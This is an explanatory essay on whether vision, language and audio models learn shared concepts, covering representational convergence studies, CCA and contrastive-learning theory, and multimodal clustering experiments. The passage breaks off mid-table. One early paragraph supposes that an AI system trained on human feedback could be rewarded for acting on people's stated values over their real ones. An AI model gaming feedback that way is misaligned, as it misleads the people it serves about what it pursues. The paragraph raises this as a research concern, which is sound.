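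The hypothesis doesn't require two learners to match on all similarities. They could both have a category for wolves but differ on whether wolves are more like foxes or bears. The concepts a learner has also depend on its experience. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but would probably recognise it as a distinct thing once they saw it. A model trained on photographs might have a category for wolves before it receives a recording of a howl.

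Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which is easier to do and to check if the systems use human concepts. In the interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, on AXRP, Wentworth explains that neural networks are too large to understand by reading their numbers. He wants a mathematical way to recover a system's model of the world from its internals. If that model contains something close to the human concept of a wolf, researchers could find it, inspect it and use it to specify a goal. If it contains a different concept that happens to fit the training data, the goal could go wrong later, just as a system that used the husky classifier's concept of a wolf to decide what to protect would protect anything standing in snow.

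Shared concepts would not solve the whole problem. A system that understands what people value probably also understands what they say they value, and training on human feedback could reward it for acting on those stated values instead. Models could also share concepts that people lack, so agreement among models would not guarantee agreement with people.

### What happens in a larger collection

Koepke and colleagues argue that the original evidence shows only coarse agreement, because Huh and colleagues used just 1,024 image-caption pairs. In a collection that small, both models may place the same two cars closest together because there are no other cars. In a larger one, the vision model might place a car closest to another in the same pose, while the language model might place its caption closest to one about the same make.

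The fall in agreement described earlier, from 0.135 to 0.008, was measured between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters, using ten neighbours. With one neighbour, agreement fell from 0.058 on 1,024 items to 0.001 on 15 million. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours was instead set at 1% of the collection.

The score of 0.008 is still roughly 12,000 times what chance would give, so the two models are clearly related. But Koepke and colleagues report that most of the matches left in the larger collections were near-duplicates that their filter missed, such as two slightly different crops of one picture. They add that identical representations would agree at every scale, however small the chance level.

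Larger collections might make any two models disagree, so Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same modality. As the collection grew to a million items, two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour 59% to 62% of the time, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so 35% to 45% of the time. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder agreed less, but their agreement was much more stable than that between vision and language models. Agreement between vision and language models still fell as the collection grew when the experimenters used stronger models or other model families, and when they chose the best pair of layers again for each collection size.

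The trend for stronger language models to match vision models more closely also depends on scale. With a million items, stronger language models no longer matched DINOv2 better when the comparison used each item's ten nearest neighbours, but they did when it used the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues also fitted the trend to the 19 language models used in the original study and tested it on 36 others, mostly newer. It partly held when they measured strength by common-sense inference or text prediction. When they used tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, it predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than guessing their average. These experiments used only vision models from the DINOv2 family, so a better vision model might still raise the agreement.

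Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with video and with sound, using collections of up to 100,000 items. As the collections grew, the agreement of text with both video and sound again fell when the number of neighbours was fixed, but it stayed stable when the number was set to 1% of the collection. Stronger language models matched the video encoder slightly better, but not the audio encoder. The lack of improvement for audio may be due to the short audio captions, and both tests covered fewer models than the test with images.

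Another of their results reflects the measure more than the models. When they increased the number of generated images per caption from one to twelve, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012, but CKA and RSA barely changed. Extra images of the same scene fill the vision model's list of neighbours, while the language model's list contains other captions, so the score falls even if the two models organise scenes in the same way.

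### Where vision and language differ

To locate the disagreement, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write detailed descriptions of ImageNet photographs, which have class labels. They compared the agreement between vision and language models with the *vision ceiling*, the agreement between two vision models on the same photographs.

| Measure | Agreement between vision and language |
|---|---|
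| CKA | 83–92% of the vision ceiling |
| RSA over all photographs | 51–58% of the vision ceiling |
| RSA within each class | 77–85% of the vision ceiling |
| RSA between class averages | 0.79, against 0.94 for the weakest vision pair |

Since CKA mainly reflects broad directions of variation, the gap between the first two rows suggests that vision and language agree best on broad structure. The last two rows do not add support for this. A score of 0.79 is 84% of 0.94, and 84% is within the range for photographs of the same class. RSA over all photographs also compares individual photographs from different classes, such as one husky with one sledge, which neither class measure does.

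Koepke and colleagues separated broad from fine structure more directly by reducing each model's representations of 5,000 photographs or their descriptions to the directions along which they varied most. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with the first three directions, which held only about 30% of the variation in each model. Adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. The same procedure hardly lowered the agreement between two vision models or two language models, so the remaining directions were not just noise. Across twelve language models, the extra directions lowered RSA with vision models by 0.10 to 0.25 for individual photographs, but by only 0.05 to 0.08 for class averages. Much of the disagreement between vision and language models is therefore about how to arrange individual photographs.

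Longer captions narrow the gap between vision and language models but do not close it. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions increase agreement. In Koepke and colleagues' later tests, the increase levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, longer captions raised RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, while RSA between language models was 0.92 or higher. Recaptioning a million images with descriptions of about 500 words raised the neighbour scores, but they still fell as the collection grew.

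The limit on caption length may partly come from the method. The experimenters averaged each language model's vectors over all the words of a description, which could blur the details of a long description. The close agreement among the language models doesn't rule this out, because averaging could blur the same details in all of them.

None of these scores directly tests the boundary between dogs and wolves. With 1,000 classes, there are almost 500,000 pairs, and in most of them the two classes are as different as wolves and teapots. Two models can agree on most of these pairs and still disagree about wolves and huskies.

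### Neighbours, distances and boundaries

Gröger and colleagues raised a different objection to the original trend. They shuffled the captions to find how much agreement each pair of models would show without any real match, and repeated the search for the best pair of layers on every shuffle. If $s$ is the observed score and $\tau$ a score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

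$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and language-model strength from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The result was similar for video, although shared neighbours increased with language-model strength only for the larger video encoders.

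Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Koepke and colleagues respond that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are too many to count as local, and that the remaining trend therefore still reflects coarse structure.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important difference is between relations and distances, whatever the scale. The researchers link all the items in each model into a *minimum spanning tree*, the network that connects them with the least total length, and count the links that two models share. After calibration, stronger models share more links as well as more neighbours. The trend flattens when the links must also have similar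 lengths. At the strictest setting, a link twice as long in one model as in the other counts for almost nothing.

Concept boundaries depend on those lengths. In the earlier made-up example of five animals, the tree based on look and the tree based on sound have the same links, because both place the animals in the same order from the beagle to the Arctic wolf. But the longest link is in a different place in each tree, so cutting each tree at its longest link groups the German shepherd with the wolves by look and with the dogs by sound.

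Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) have since defended parts of the original hypothesis. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, they argue that calibration can remove a real trend in CKA. The chance level of the best score over all layers depends on the model's representations, so calibration can subtract more from some models than from others. For one family of language models, it turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). At fixed layers, the calibrated trend kept its original sign, so they consider convergence in overall geometry an open question. They also found that about 88% of the shared tree links in their tests join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to a comparison of neighbours.

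Shi and colleagues also attribute at least part of the fall in Koepke and colleagues' scores to the larger collection. An item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so the same measure tests finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues agree that the test becomes finer, but they show that two models of the same modality can still agree at this scale, while vision and language models do not. This counts against the strong claim that vision and language models have reached the same representation, although more capable models might still get closer to it.

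Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why models share neighbours more than distances. They propose that a model represents a thing $X$ as a weighted sum of its attributes,

$$f(X)=A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big)+\eta .$$

Here $Z(X)$ has a 1 for each attribute the thing has and a 0 for each it lacks, and is the same for every model. The weights $M(X)$, the directions $A$ that stand for the attributes, and the noise $\eta$ differ between models, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. As evidence for this view, Bangachev and colleagues extracted sparse features meant to capture such attributes and found that these often match across modalities better than the original vectors do. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones, as would be expected if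 more data reduced the noise.

The weights could explain why models agree on broad categories but place finer boundaries differently. Suppose each animal has three attributes: its family, its looks and its way of life. A husky, a wolf and a beagle are all canines. The husky looks like the wolf but lives with people, as the beagle does, so it shares two attributes with each. Ignore noise and treat the attributes' directions as perpendicular. If a vision model gives looks a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, the husky's cosine similarity is 0.83 to the wolf and 0.33 to the beagle. If a language model instead gives way of life the weight of 2, the two figures swap. Both models separate all three animals from a trout, but only the language model groups the husky with the beagle.

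Joint training could bring these weights closer together, so it could help more with distinctions such as that between huskies and wolves than with that between animals and buildings, where separate models already largely agree.

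## Which distinctions agreement between modalities can recover

Training that rewards agreement between modalities can separate huskies from wolves only if their difference shows in more than one modality. A short calculation shows this for simple linear methods, and researchers have since extended much of the argument to contrastive learning. The calculation explains why people hope for cleaner categories, but it also identifies distinctions that a model will lose.

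### Why variation within a category cancels

Suppose that each animal in a collection comes with a photograph $x$ and a recording $y$, both lists of measurements that average zero over the whole collection. Category $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the animals, and its average photograph and recording are $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$. An individual animal differs from these averages by $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$, so $x=\mu_i+\varepsilon$ and $y=\nu_i+\eta$. The *cross-covariance*, $\mathbb E[xy^\top]$, is a table of how each measurement in the photographs varies with each measurement in the recordings. Multiplying it out gives

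$$\mathbb E[xy^\top]=\sum_i w_i\Big(\mu_i\nu_i^\top+\mu_i\,\mathbb E_i[\eta]^\top+\mathbb E_i[\varepsilon]\,\nu_i^\top+\mathbb E_i[\varepsilon\eta^\top]\Big),$$

where $\mathbb E_i$ is the average over category $i$. The second and third terms are zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The fourth is zero if photographs and recordings are uncorrelated within each category. What remains is

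$$\mathbb E[xy^\top]=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i\nu_i^\top .$$

Only the category averages remain. Lighting may vary widely among photographs of dogs, and the covariance of the photographs alone includes all of that variation, but lighting adds nothing to this table unless it varies with the sound.

Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Multi-View Clustering via Canonical Correlation Analysis*, built a clustering method on this fact. With $k$ categories, the table has rank at most $k-1$. If its rank is exactly $k-1$, its leading directions span the category averages, so a learner can find, without labels, the directions in which the averages differ.

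For a worked example, let half the animals be dogs and half wolves. Each photograph has two measurements, body shape and brightness, and each recording has two, voice and background noise. Wolves average +1 on shape and voice and dogs average −1, with a standard deviation of 1 within each species. Brightness and background noise average 0 for both species and have a standard deviation of 5. All the measurements are independent within a species. Then

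$$\mathbb E[xx^\top]=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbb E[xy^\top]=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, would reduce the photographs to their brightness and mix the two species completely. The only nonzero entry in the cross-covariance links shape to voice, so a learner that uses it keeps shape and drops brightness.

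Sharpness, defined earlier as the ratio of between-category to within-category spread, rises from 4/26, or about 0.15, to 4. Yet no animal has become easier to identify. The best border based on body shape mislabels 15.9% of photographs, and adding brightness would not reduce that error, even for someone who knew the species of every training animal. Using the photograph and the recording together would cut the error to 7.9%, but that gain comes from having both inputs when identifying the animal.

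*Canonical correlation analysis*, or CCA, finds the pair of directions, one in each modality, whose values are most strongly correlated. Here the directions are shape and voice, and their correlation is $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 2}=0.5$. Linear discriminant analysis uses labels to find the direction that best separates the categories relative to the spread within them. In *Joint association and classification analysis of multi-view data*, Zhang and Gaynanova (2018) prove that the two methods find the same directions if the modalities are uncorrelated within each category and every category has the same internal covariance. Pairing can therefore replace labels for finding these directions, at least with unlimited data.

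### How much separation two modalities need

Clustering algorithms usually come with a guarantee that holds only if the category averages are far enough apart. For Gaussian categories, Chaudhuri and colleagues require this distance in just one of the two modalities:

$$\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert\ \ge\ C\,\sigma^*\,k^{1/4}\sqrt{\log(kn/\delta)} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure and $C$ a constant. The important quantity is $\sigma^*$, the largest standard deviation of any category within the subspace that contains the averages. Several earlier guarantees used the largest standard deviation in any direction, which in the example would be 5 because of brightness, whereas $\sigma^*$ is 1. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that joining the two inputs into one vector and applying the earlier algorithms would not have given this guarantee.

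The classes may overlap heavily in the second modality as long as it carries some signal, but the theorem requires many more examples when that signal is weak. The number required grows with the inverse square of the weakest correlation between the modalities, so a drop in that correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 means at least 25 times as many examples.

*A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models* (2012) requires no minimum separation between categories, under similar assumptions about the views. However, its algorithm recovers the categories' averages, which are not enough to tell a learner which of two overlapping categories an animal belongs to.

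Chaudhuri and colleagues tested their method on video of 41 people, each speaking ten sentences. They used PCA or CCA to reduce the face images or the sound to fewer dimensions. They then clustered the result and counted how many speakers a typical cluster contained, with 1 being a perfect score.

| What they clustered | PCA | CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Sound | 35.3 | 12.5 |
| Faces, partly covered | 6.1 | 1.4 |
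| Faces, shifted in the frame | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Sound, paired with shifted faces | 35.3 | 13.4 |

The faces, filmed in a studio, were already easy to tell apart, and adding sound made those results slightly worse. Combining the two improved the results for sound a great deal. It did the same for partly covered faces, because nothing in the sound corresponded to the covering.

### Huskies, snow and size

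The formula for the cross-covariance also determines what a learner will miss. Huskies howl much as wolves do. Take equal numbers of three animals, with two measurements of appearance and one of sound:

| Animal | Build | Facial markings | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Husky | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Beagle | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The entry for build and sound is $\tfrac13(1+1+4)=2$. The entry for markings and sound is $\tfrac13(1-1+0)=0$. Wolves and huskies differ plainly in their markings, but the learner drops the markings because the two animals sound the same.

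Bansal, Kavis and Sanghavi (2024), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Gaussian Mixture Models*, find the same limit in contrastive training with linear encoders. When both members of a pair are examples of the same category in one modality, the InfoNCE loss recovers every direction that helps separate the categories. With two modalities, the loss used for CLIP still ignores directions that carry only noise, but it may recover only some of the useful ones. Pairing images with captions that say "husky" or "wolf" could recover the markings that distinguish the animals, even though their howls do not differ.

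Snow causes a different problem because it differs between species, and the calculation removes only variation *within* a category. Suppose that 95% of wolf photographs and 5% of dog photographs show snow, coded as +1 for snow and −1 for none. The average is then 0.9 for wolves and −0.9 for dogs, and the variance within each species is 0.19. In the two-species example, both discriminant analysis and CCA weight each measurement in proportion to its average divided by its variance, which is 1 for body shape and about 4.7 for snow. A howl contains no snow, but a learner that matches photographs to howls still relies on snow, for the same reason that a learner with true labels would. In the husky experiment, where snow and species coincided exactly, an encoder given only information about snow could have matched every photograph to the right kind of howl.

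Some differences within a species are also both visible and audible. A large dog fills more of its picture and has a deeper voice than a small one. Suppose the two-species example used size in the picture instead of brightness, and pitch instead of background noise. Body size has variance 1 and the same average in both species. Each unit of body size raises size in the picture by two units and lowers pitch by two, and each measurement has independent noise with variance 1. Both measurements then have a variance of 5 and their covariance is −4, so the correlation has a strength of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for shape and voice, and CCA finds size first. A representation with room for only one number would record how big the animal is and nothing about whether it is a wolf. With two numbers, the learner would keep both distinctions, but the pairs don't indicate which one defines the category.

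Zhang and Gaynanova prove the general version, in which every factor that the modalities share adds its own pair of canonical directions, and directions unrelated to the category may come first. Chaudhuri and colleagues had such a factor in their recordings, because the sound being spoken affects both the voice and the face. They shuffled one modality within each sentence, which breaks the link between a sound and its mouth shape but still pairs each voice with its speaker's face. This works only if the experimenter knows that one person speaks throughout the sentence.

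### A theorem for contrastive learning

Neural networks aren't linear, and photographs are not sums of category averages and noise. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, replace these assumptions with a more general account of how the data arise. Each pair comes from hidden factors of four kinds. The *content* $c$ is identical in both modalities, such as the species of an animal. The *style* $s$ is only loosely shared, and may change to $\tilde s$ in the second modality. The remaining factors, $m_1$ and $m_2$, affect one modality each. The observations are

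$$x_1=f_1(c,s,m_1),\qquad x_2=f_2(c,\tilde s,m_2).$$

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ can be complicated but must be smooth and reversible, so each observation determines its own hidden factors exactly. All factors must be continuous, and each style factor must have some chance of changing between the modalities. The factors specific to one modality must be independent of the rest.

The theorem concerns two encoders, $g_1$ and $g_2$, that minimise an idealised contrastive loss,

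$$\mathbb E\lVert g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\rVert-\tfrac12\big(H(g_1(x_1))+H(g_2(x_2))\big),$$

where each encoder outputs as many numbers as there are content factors, all between 0 and 1. The first term is zero only if the encoders give both members of every pair the same output. An image encoder that used $m_1$, say the camera angle, could not achieve this, because the other modality contains no trace of it. The entropy terms $H$ reward outputs that vary as much as possible, which stops the encoders from leaving out part of the content. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that the encoders *block-identify* the content, meaning that the output is $h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. It contains all the information about the content factors as a group and none about the others, though it may scramble the content factors together.

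In this model, every photograph reveals its species exactly, so the best encoder gains nothing from using snow as long as wolves sometimes appear without it. But in a dark or distant photograph, snow is still a clue, and the linear example shows how heavily a learner can weight it.

In simulations, a regression on the trained encoders' outputs could predict content with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95, but could not predict factors specific to one modality ($R^2$ of 0). It also could not predict style when all the factors were independent. When factors of the same kind were correlated, the $R^2$ for style averaged 0.56, because correlated content factors take up less room in the output, leaving some for style. The $R^2$ for style reached 0.89 when content also influenced style.

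Daunhawer and colleagues then rendered images of a coloured object, such as a cow or a teapot, and generated a caption for each. The captions always gave the object's shape and rough position. They also named its colour, but from a randomly chosen palette, so the same hue could get different names. The object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour affected only the image. With at least three or four output numbers, the encoders captured shape and position well. With more, they also captured the object's colour. They mostly discarded the factors that affected only the image, regardless of how many outputs they had. However, the text encoder retained some information about phrasing. From its output, a classifier could identify which of five phrasings a caption used, with 48% to 80% accuracy. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete. Species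 are discrete too, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

Discarding the background keeps a model from relying on snow, but the loss treats every factor that appears in only one modality the same way. If captions say "banana" and never mention colour, a green banana and a ripe one can end up with the same representation. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) makes the general point that, at the optimum, contrastive learning does not reward an encoder for keeping information that the other modality lacks, even if a later task depends on it.

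### Two limits of the theorem

The ideal encoders also don't make concepts sharper. Because they maximise entropy, their outputs are spread evenly over the available range. With one content factor, an encoder must therefore output the share of animals with a lower value of that factor (or the share with a higher value). If dogs and wolves form two clusters along the factor, separated by a wide gap that holds 1% of the animals, that gap takes up only 1% of the output range. The output still separates dogs from wolves, but the gap that made the boundary sharp is nearly gone. Real training may not shrink the gap this much, because the usual contrastive loss doesn't necessarily have the same minimum as the idealised loss.

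Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise that caveat in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, and they also found a gap in this line of proofs. With two content factors, each between 0 and 1, an encoder can treat the second as an angle, wind it twice around a disc and then reshape the disc into a square. The outputs still fill the square evenly, both modalities still agree, and the loss is at its minimum. But the points (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6) have the same output, so two quite different animals could get identical representations in both modalities. Daunhawer and colleagues' conditions don't exclude such an encoder.

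Cai and colleagues therefore claim only *local* recovery, in which animals with nearly the same content remain distinguishable but animals with very different content may share a representation. The high $R^2$ in the simulations suggests that training doesn't normally find solutions with this kind of overlap.

### How captions decide what counts as shared

Cai and colleagues modelled captions that describe images incompletely or wrongly. A caption can omit a factor, such as a cat's size, or sometimes get one wrong, as when it calls a black cat red. They prove that the ideal encoders depend only on the factors that captions always include and never alter. This is true even of the image encoder, although the image shows every factor.

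More data of the same kind doesn't recover a distinction that the captions omit. If a billion captions never mention the texture of an animal's coat, the best encoder for them leaves texture out, as it would with a million. Stronger models trained on such pairs could agree more closely on a concept that still lacks a plainly visible feature.

To test this, Cai and colleagues used photographs of objects with seven independent, labelled factors, and generated captions that named between one and five of them. Classifiers trained on the image encoder's outputs could identify the factors named in the captions but did poorly on the others. When captions named five factors but usually gave random values for some of them, the classifiers did poorly on those too. In a second set of images, the factors influenced one another, so a classifier could partly predict omitted factors from the ones that captions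 mentioned. Similarly, if captions mention breed but not coat texture, a model might still retain some information about texture because it goes with breed.

They also counted words in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. The average colour in their list appeared in 2.16% of captions and the average object in 1.63%, but the average kind of photographic post-processing appeared in only 0.012%. Two CLIP-style models trained on the collection were better at recognising animals and objects than emotions or personality traits, which captions seldom mention. This is weak evidence for the theory, since emotions are also harder to see. The counts also don't measure how often captions leave out a colour that is visible in the image.

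Leaving details out of captions can be useful. If captions describe animals but never their surroundings, training on them should make an image encoder rely less on background features such as snow. In Cai and colleagues' simulations, leaving out the factors whose distribution later changed improved classification after the change. It also made the encoder worse at tasks that needed those factors, so whoever writes the captions has to know in advance which factors will be unreliable.

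### Methods that keep more than the overlap

The theorem of Daunhawer and colleagues covers two modalities and one set of factors shared by both. Sight, sound and language overlap in a more complicated way, since a caption or a photograph may convey a wolf's colour but a howl does not. Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, prove that a learner can recover the factors shared by each subset of modalities. They also drop the requirement that the functions producing the data be reversible for every possible observation. That requirement is unrealistic for images because most arrangements of pixels are not pictures of anything.

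A second theorem shows that each factor can be recovered individually, including those specific to one modality, but only if every modality has another with which it shares no factors, even indirectly through a third. This condition may be plausible for some collections of medical tests. Photographs, recordings and captions of the same animals don't meet it, because they all share factors.

Datasets with all three modalities are also scarcer than datasets with only two. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) shows that a learner can recover shared factors from separate pairings if the pairings together constrain every factor. For example, photographs paired with sounds could determine one part of the concept of a wolf, and photographs paired with captions could determine another.

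Other methods give the unshared information a place of its own. Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, yet distinct*, split each input's representation into a shared vector and a private one. For input $i$, let $s_m^i$ be the shared vector from modality $m$, and let the anchor $a^i$ be the average of these vectors over all $M$ modalities, rescaled to length 1. In a batch of $B$ inputs, training minimises

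$$-\frac{1}{MB}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{\exp(s_m^i\cdot a^i/\tau)}{\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(a^i\cdot a^j/\tau)\Big)^{\lambda}} .$$

The numerator pulls each modality towards the anchor, and the denominator pushes the anchors of different inputs apart. The setting $\lambda$ balances these two effects and controls how much private information leaks into the shared vectors. A separate objective trains the model to reconstruct each original representation, first from the anchor alone and then with the private vector added, so the private vector only has to supply what the anchor lacks. In an image-caption matching test, the shared vectors retrieved deliberately misleading captions 2.5 to 3.4 times less often than CLIP with fine-tuned output layers.

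Vo and colleagues prove that their loss block-identifies the shared factors for any number of modalities. Their proof follows the earlier ones, so the guarantee probably needs the same restriction to local recovery. They count a factor as shared only if *every* modality contains it, so adding a modality can shrink the shared part of a concept but cannot enlarge it. For example, a model of photographs and captions could hold a wolf's colour in its shared vector, but adding sound recordings would make colour private.

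Another group of methods tries to keep everything relevant to a task in one joint representation. They divide what two inputs reveal about a label $Y$ into four parts,

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S .$$

Redundancy, $R$, is the information that either input provides alone, and the unique parts, $U_1$ and $U_2$, are the information that only one of them provides. Synergy, $S$, is the information available only from both together. For example, if the label is whether a sound matches the animal in a picture, the picture and the sound may each give no clue alone. Ordinary contrastive learning captures mainly $R$. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) cites a proof by Liang and colleagues that contrastive learning performs worse as more of the relevant information is unique to one modality.

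CoMM (Dufumier and colleagues, 2024) contrasts altered versions of the whole multimodal input with each other, instead of contrasting one modality with the other. In theory, this preserves all four parts. *InfMasking* (2025) argues that in practice CoMM favours the redundant and unique parts, and tries to capture more synergy by training on fused representations of partly hidden inputs.

*SynCo* (2026) spells out that the guarantee for CoMM holds only if the experimenter's alterations to the inputs preserve the information about $Y$, which is unspecified during training. Randomly changing a photograph's colours, a common alteration, is harmless when the task is to tell dogs from wolves, but it destroys the information needed to tell a green banana from a ripe one. The experimenter must therefore decide in advance which differences might matter. If the alterations leave the background intact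 to be safe, nothing in training pushes the model to discard background details such as snow.

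## Whether a second or third modality improves learned categories

In theory, a second modality can help a model divide its categories or make it drop useful distinctions. To find out which happens in practice, researchers train models with the same architecture on the same data and change only the modalities. An early comparison tested *cross-modal deep clustering* (XDC), the deep-network successor to de Sa and Ballard's algorithm.

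### Sound as a teacher for video

*Self-Supervised Learning by Cross-Modal Audio-Video Clustering* trained a video encoder and an audio encoder from random weights on Kinetics, a collection of about 240,000 ten-second clips of human actions, without using the action labels. It grouped the clips by the similarity of their representations and trained an encoder to predict each clip's group. It then regrouped the clips with the improved encoder and trained again, usually for five or six rounds.

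The four variants differed in which groups the video and audio encoders had to predict. In the single-modality version, each encoder predicted only its own modality's groups. In the multi-head version, each predicted both modalities' groups. The concatenation version joined each clip's video and audio vectors, grouped the joined vectors, and trained both encoders to predict those groups. In XDC, each encoder predicted only the other modality's groups.

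The experimenters then fine-tuned all of each encoder's weights on smaller, labelled datasets: UCF101 (101 kinds of action), HMDB51 (51 kinds of action) and ESC50 (50 kinds of sound).

| Training before the labelled dataset | UCF101 (video) | HMDB51 (video) | ESC50 (sound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 24.1% | 54.3% |
| Single-modality | 61.8% | 31.4% | 66.5% |
| XDC with two encoders of the same modality | 61.3% | 30.5% | 66.0% |
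| Multi-head | 68.4% | 37.1% | 70.3% |
| Concatenation | 72.9% | 37.5% | 74.8% |
| XDC | 74.2% | 39.0% | 78.0% |
| Human labels for Kinetics | 90.9% | 58.0% | 82.3% |

Unlike the single-modality version, XDC takes its groups from a second network, and that network receives a different modality. The control in the third row keeps the second network but removes the second modality, so two video encoders, or two audio encoders, train on each other's groups. This did no better than one encoder training on its own groups, which is good evidence that XDC's advantage came from the other modality.

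XDC also did better than the version that clusters joined audio and video vectors, even though those vectors contain more information. The researchers suggest that clustering joined vectors groups two clips together only if they both look and sound alike. Groups based on sound alone can contain clips that look very different, so the video encoder has to learn what those clips have in common.

These accuracies are only an indirect measure of concept boundaries. The final categories came from the labelled datasets, so the scores mainly show which encoder was the best starting point for learning them. The experimenters also tested frozen encoders, which is closer to a linear probe, but in those tests they compared XDC with encoders trained on labels, not with single-modality clustering.

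The experimenters examined XDC's groups directly by measuring *purity*, the share of a group that belongs to its most common action. The purest audio group was 70% bagpipe playing. The next was 33% scuba diving and 27% snorkelling, which sound alike, while one video group mixed scuba diving with feeding fish. The least pure groups had a purity of 1%. Some impurity was unavoidable because Kinetics has 400 actions and the experimenters used 128 audio groups. If the actions were equally common, even a perfect division would have an average purity of about 32%. The paper gives no purity for groups learned from one modality, so these figures don't show whether the second modality improved the groups.

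### Adding words to sight and sound

In *Multimodal Clustering Networks for Self-supervised Learning from Unlabeled Videos*, Chen, Rouditchenko and colleagues (2021) measured clusters learned from three modalities. They used 1.2 million instructional videos, with the sound and an automatic transcript of the speech. They froze the existing encoders and trained new layers that map all three modalities into one space.

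A contrastive loss pulls together the vectors for a clip's video, sound and text, one pair of modalities at a time. It also pushes apart the vectors of different clips, even when both show someone chopping onions, so Chen and colleagues added a clustering loss. They average the three vectors for each clip, group the averages into 256 clusters, and pull each modality's vector towards the centre of its clip's cluster. A third loss trains the model to reconstruct its input features, so that it doesn't discard too much information.

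On videos labelled with the steps of everyday tasks, the clusters from the method that learned from video, text and sound had an average purity of 83.8%. Two older methods that learned from video and text had 81.5% and 82.4%, and random clusters had 47.5%. On a set of cooking videos, the method with sound again had the highest purity, at 80.8% against 79.5% for the better of the two older methods. But the older methods also used different losses, so sound may not be responsible for these small gains.

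A comparison with and without sound gave a larger difference. When Chen and colleagues searched a set of cooking clips using written descriptions, the right clip was among the top ten 33.4% of the time with video alone and 45.2% with video and sound. On more general videos, the figures were 32.1% and 33.8%. Cooks in instructional videos often describe what they are doing, so the soundtrack may contain the words in the search. That would make a clip easier to find, but it wouldn't show that the model has a better visual concept of an onion.

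Chen and colleagues also tried XDC's method of training each modality on the others' clusters. With the clustering method otherwise unchanged, it ranked the right cooking clip in the top ten 41.3% of the time, against 44.3% when all three modalities predicted shared clusters. This reverses XDC's advantage over the concatenation version, probably because XDC trains separate encoders, which can benefit from different groupings, whereas a search across modalities needs one grouping that all of them share.

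Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues (2025), in *The More, the Merrier*, provide a better test of whether a third modality improves recognition from one input. They trained models on about 150,000 sets of a bird photograph, a recording and a text, covering 150 species. They then tested the models on bird videos, using only species names and no labelled examples. The first row of the table covers models trained on two modalities, and the second a model trained on all three, one pair at a time. Their own method, Contrastive Fusion (ConFu), adds a three-way objective.

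| Training | Sound only, 60 species | Images only, 60 species | Sound only, 100 species | Images only, 100 species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two modalities | 29.9% | 70.1% | 4.2% | 20.6% |
| Three modalities, in pairs | 31.1% | 69.0% | 3.9% | 20.7% |
| ConFu | 30.3% | 69.4% | 3.4% | 19.3% |

Adding the third modality changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points in either direction. A likely reason is that the texts, drawn partly from Wikipedia, already described each species, so sound could add little about how the species differ. Koutoupis and colleagues also matched photographs to recordings by species, so the experiment can't show whether sound would help a model discover the species on its own.

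Sound was more useful as an input during the test than as training data. With both inputs, ConFu reached 71.4% on the 60 species. When the video was reduced to one frame, it reached 65.5%, compared with 60.3% for the two-modality model using the image alone. Sound can therefore help a model identify a bird when visual information is limited, even if learning from sound has not improved the model's visual categories.

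### What pairs of modalities miss

Many models align only two modalities at a time. As Koutoupis and colleagues describe, ImageBind connects sound, depth and other inputs to images, and LanguageBind connects them to text. This works for wolves, because a wolf's appearance, howl and name each indicate the species. It fails for synergy, as in the earlier example of judging whether a sound matches the animal in a picture. Suppose that a collection contains the following four combinations equally often:

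| Picture | Sound | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Bark | "match" |
| Dog | Howl | "mismatch" |
| Wolf | Bark | "mismatch" |
| Wolf | Howl | "match" |

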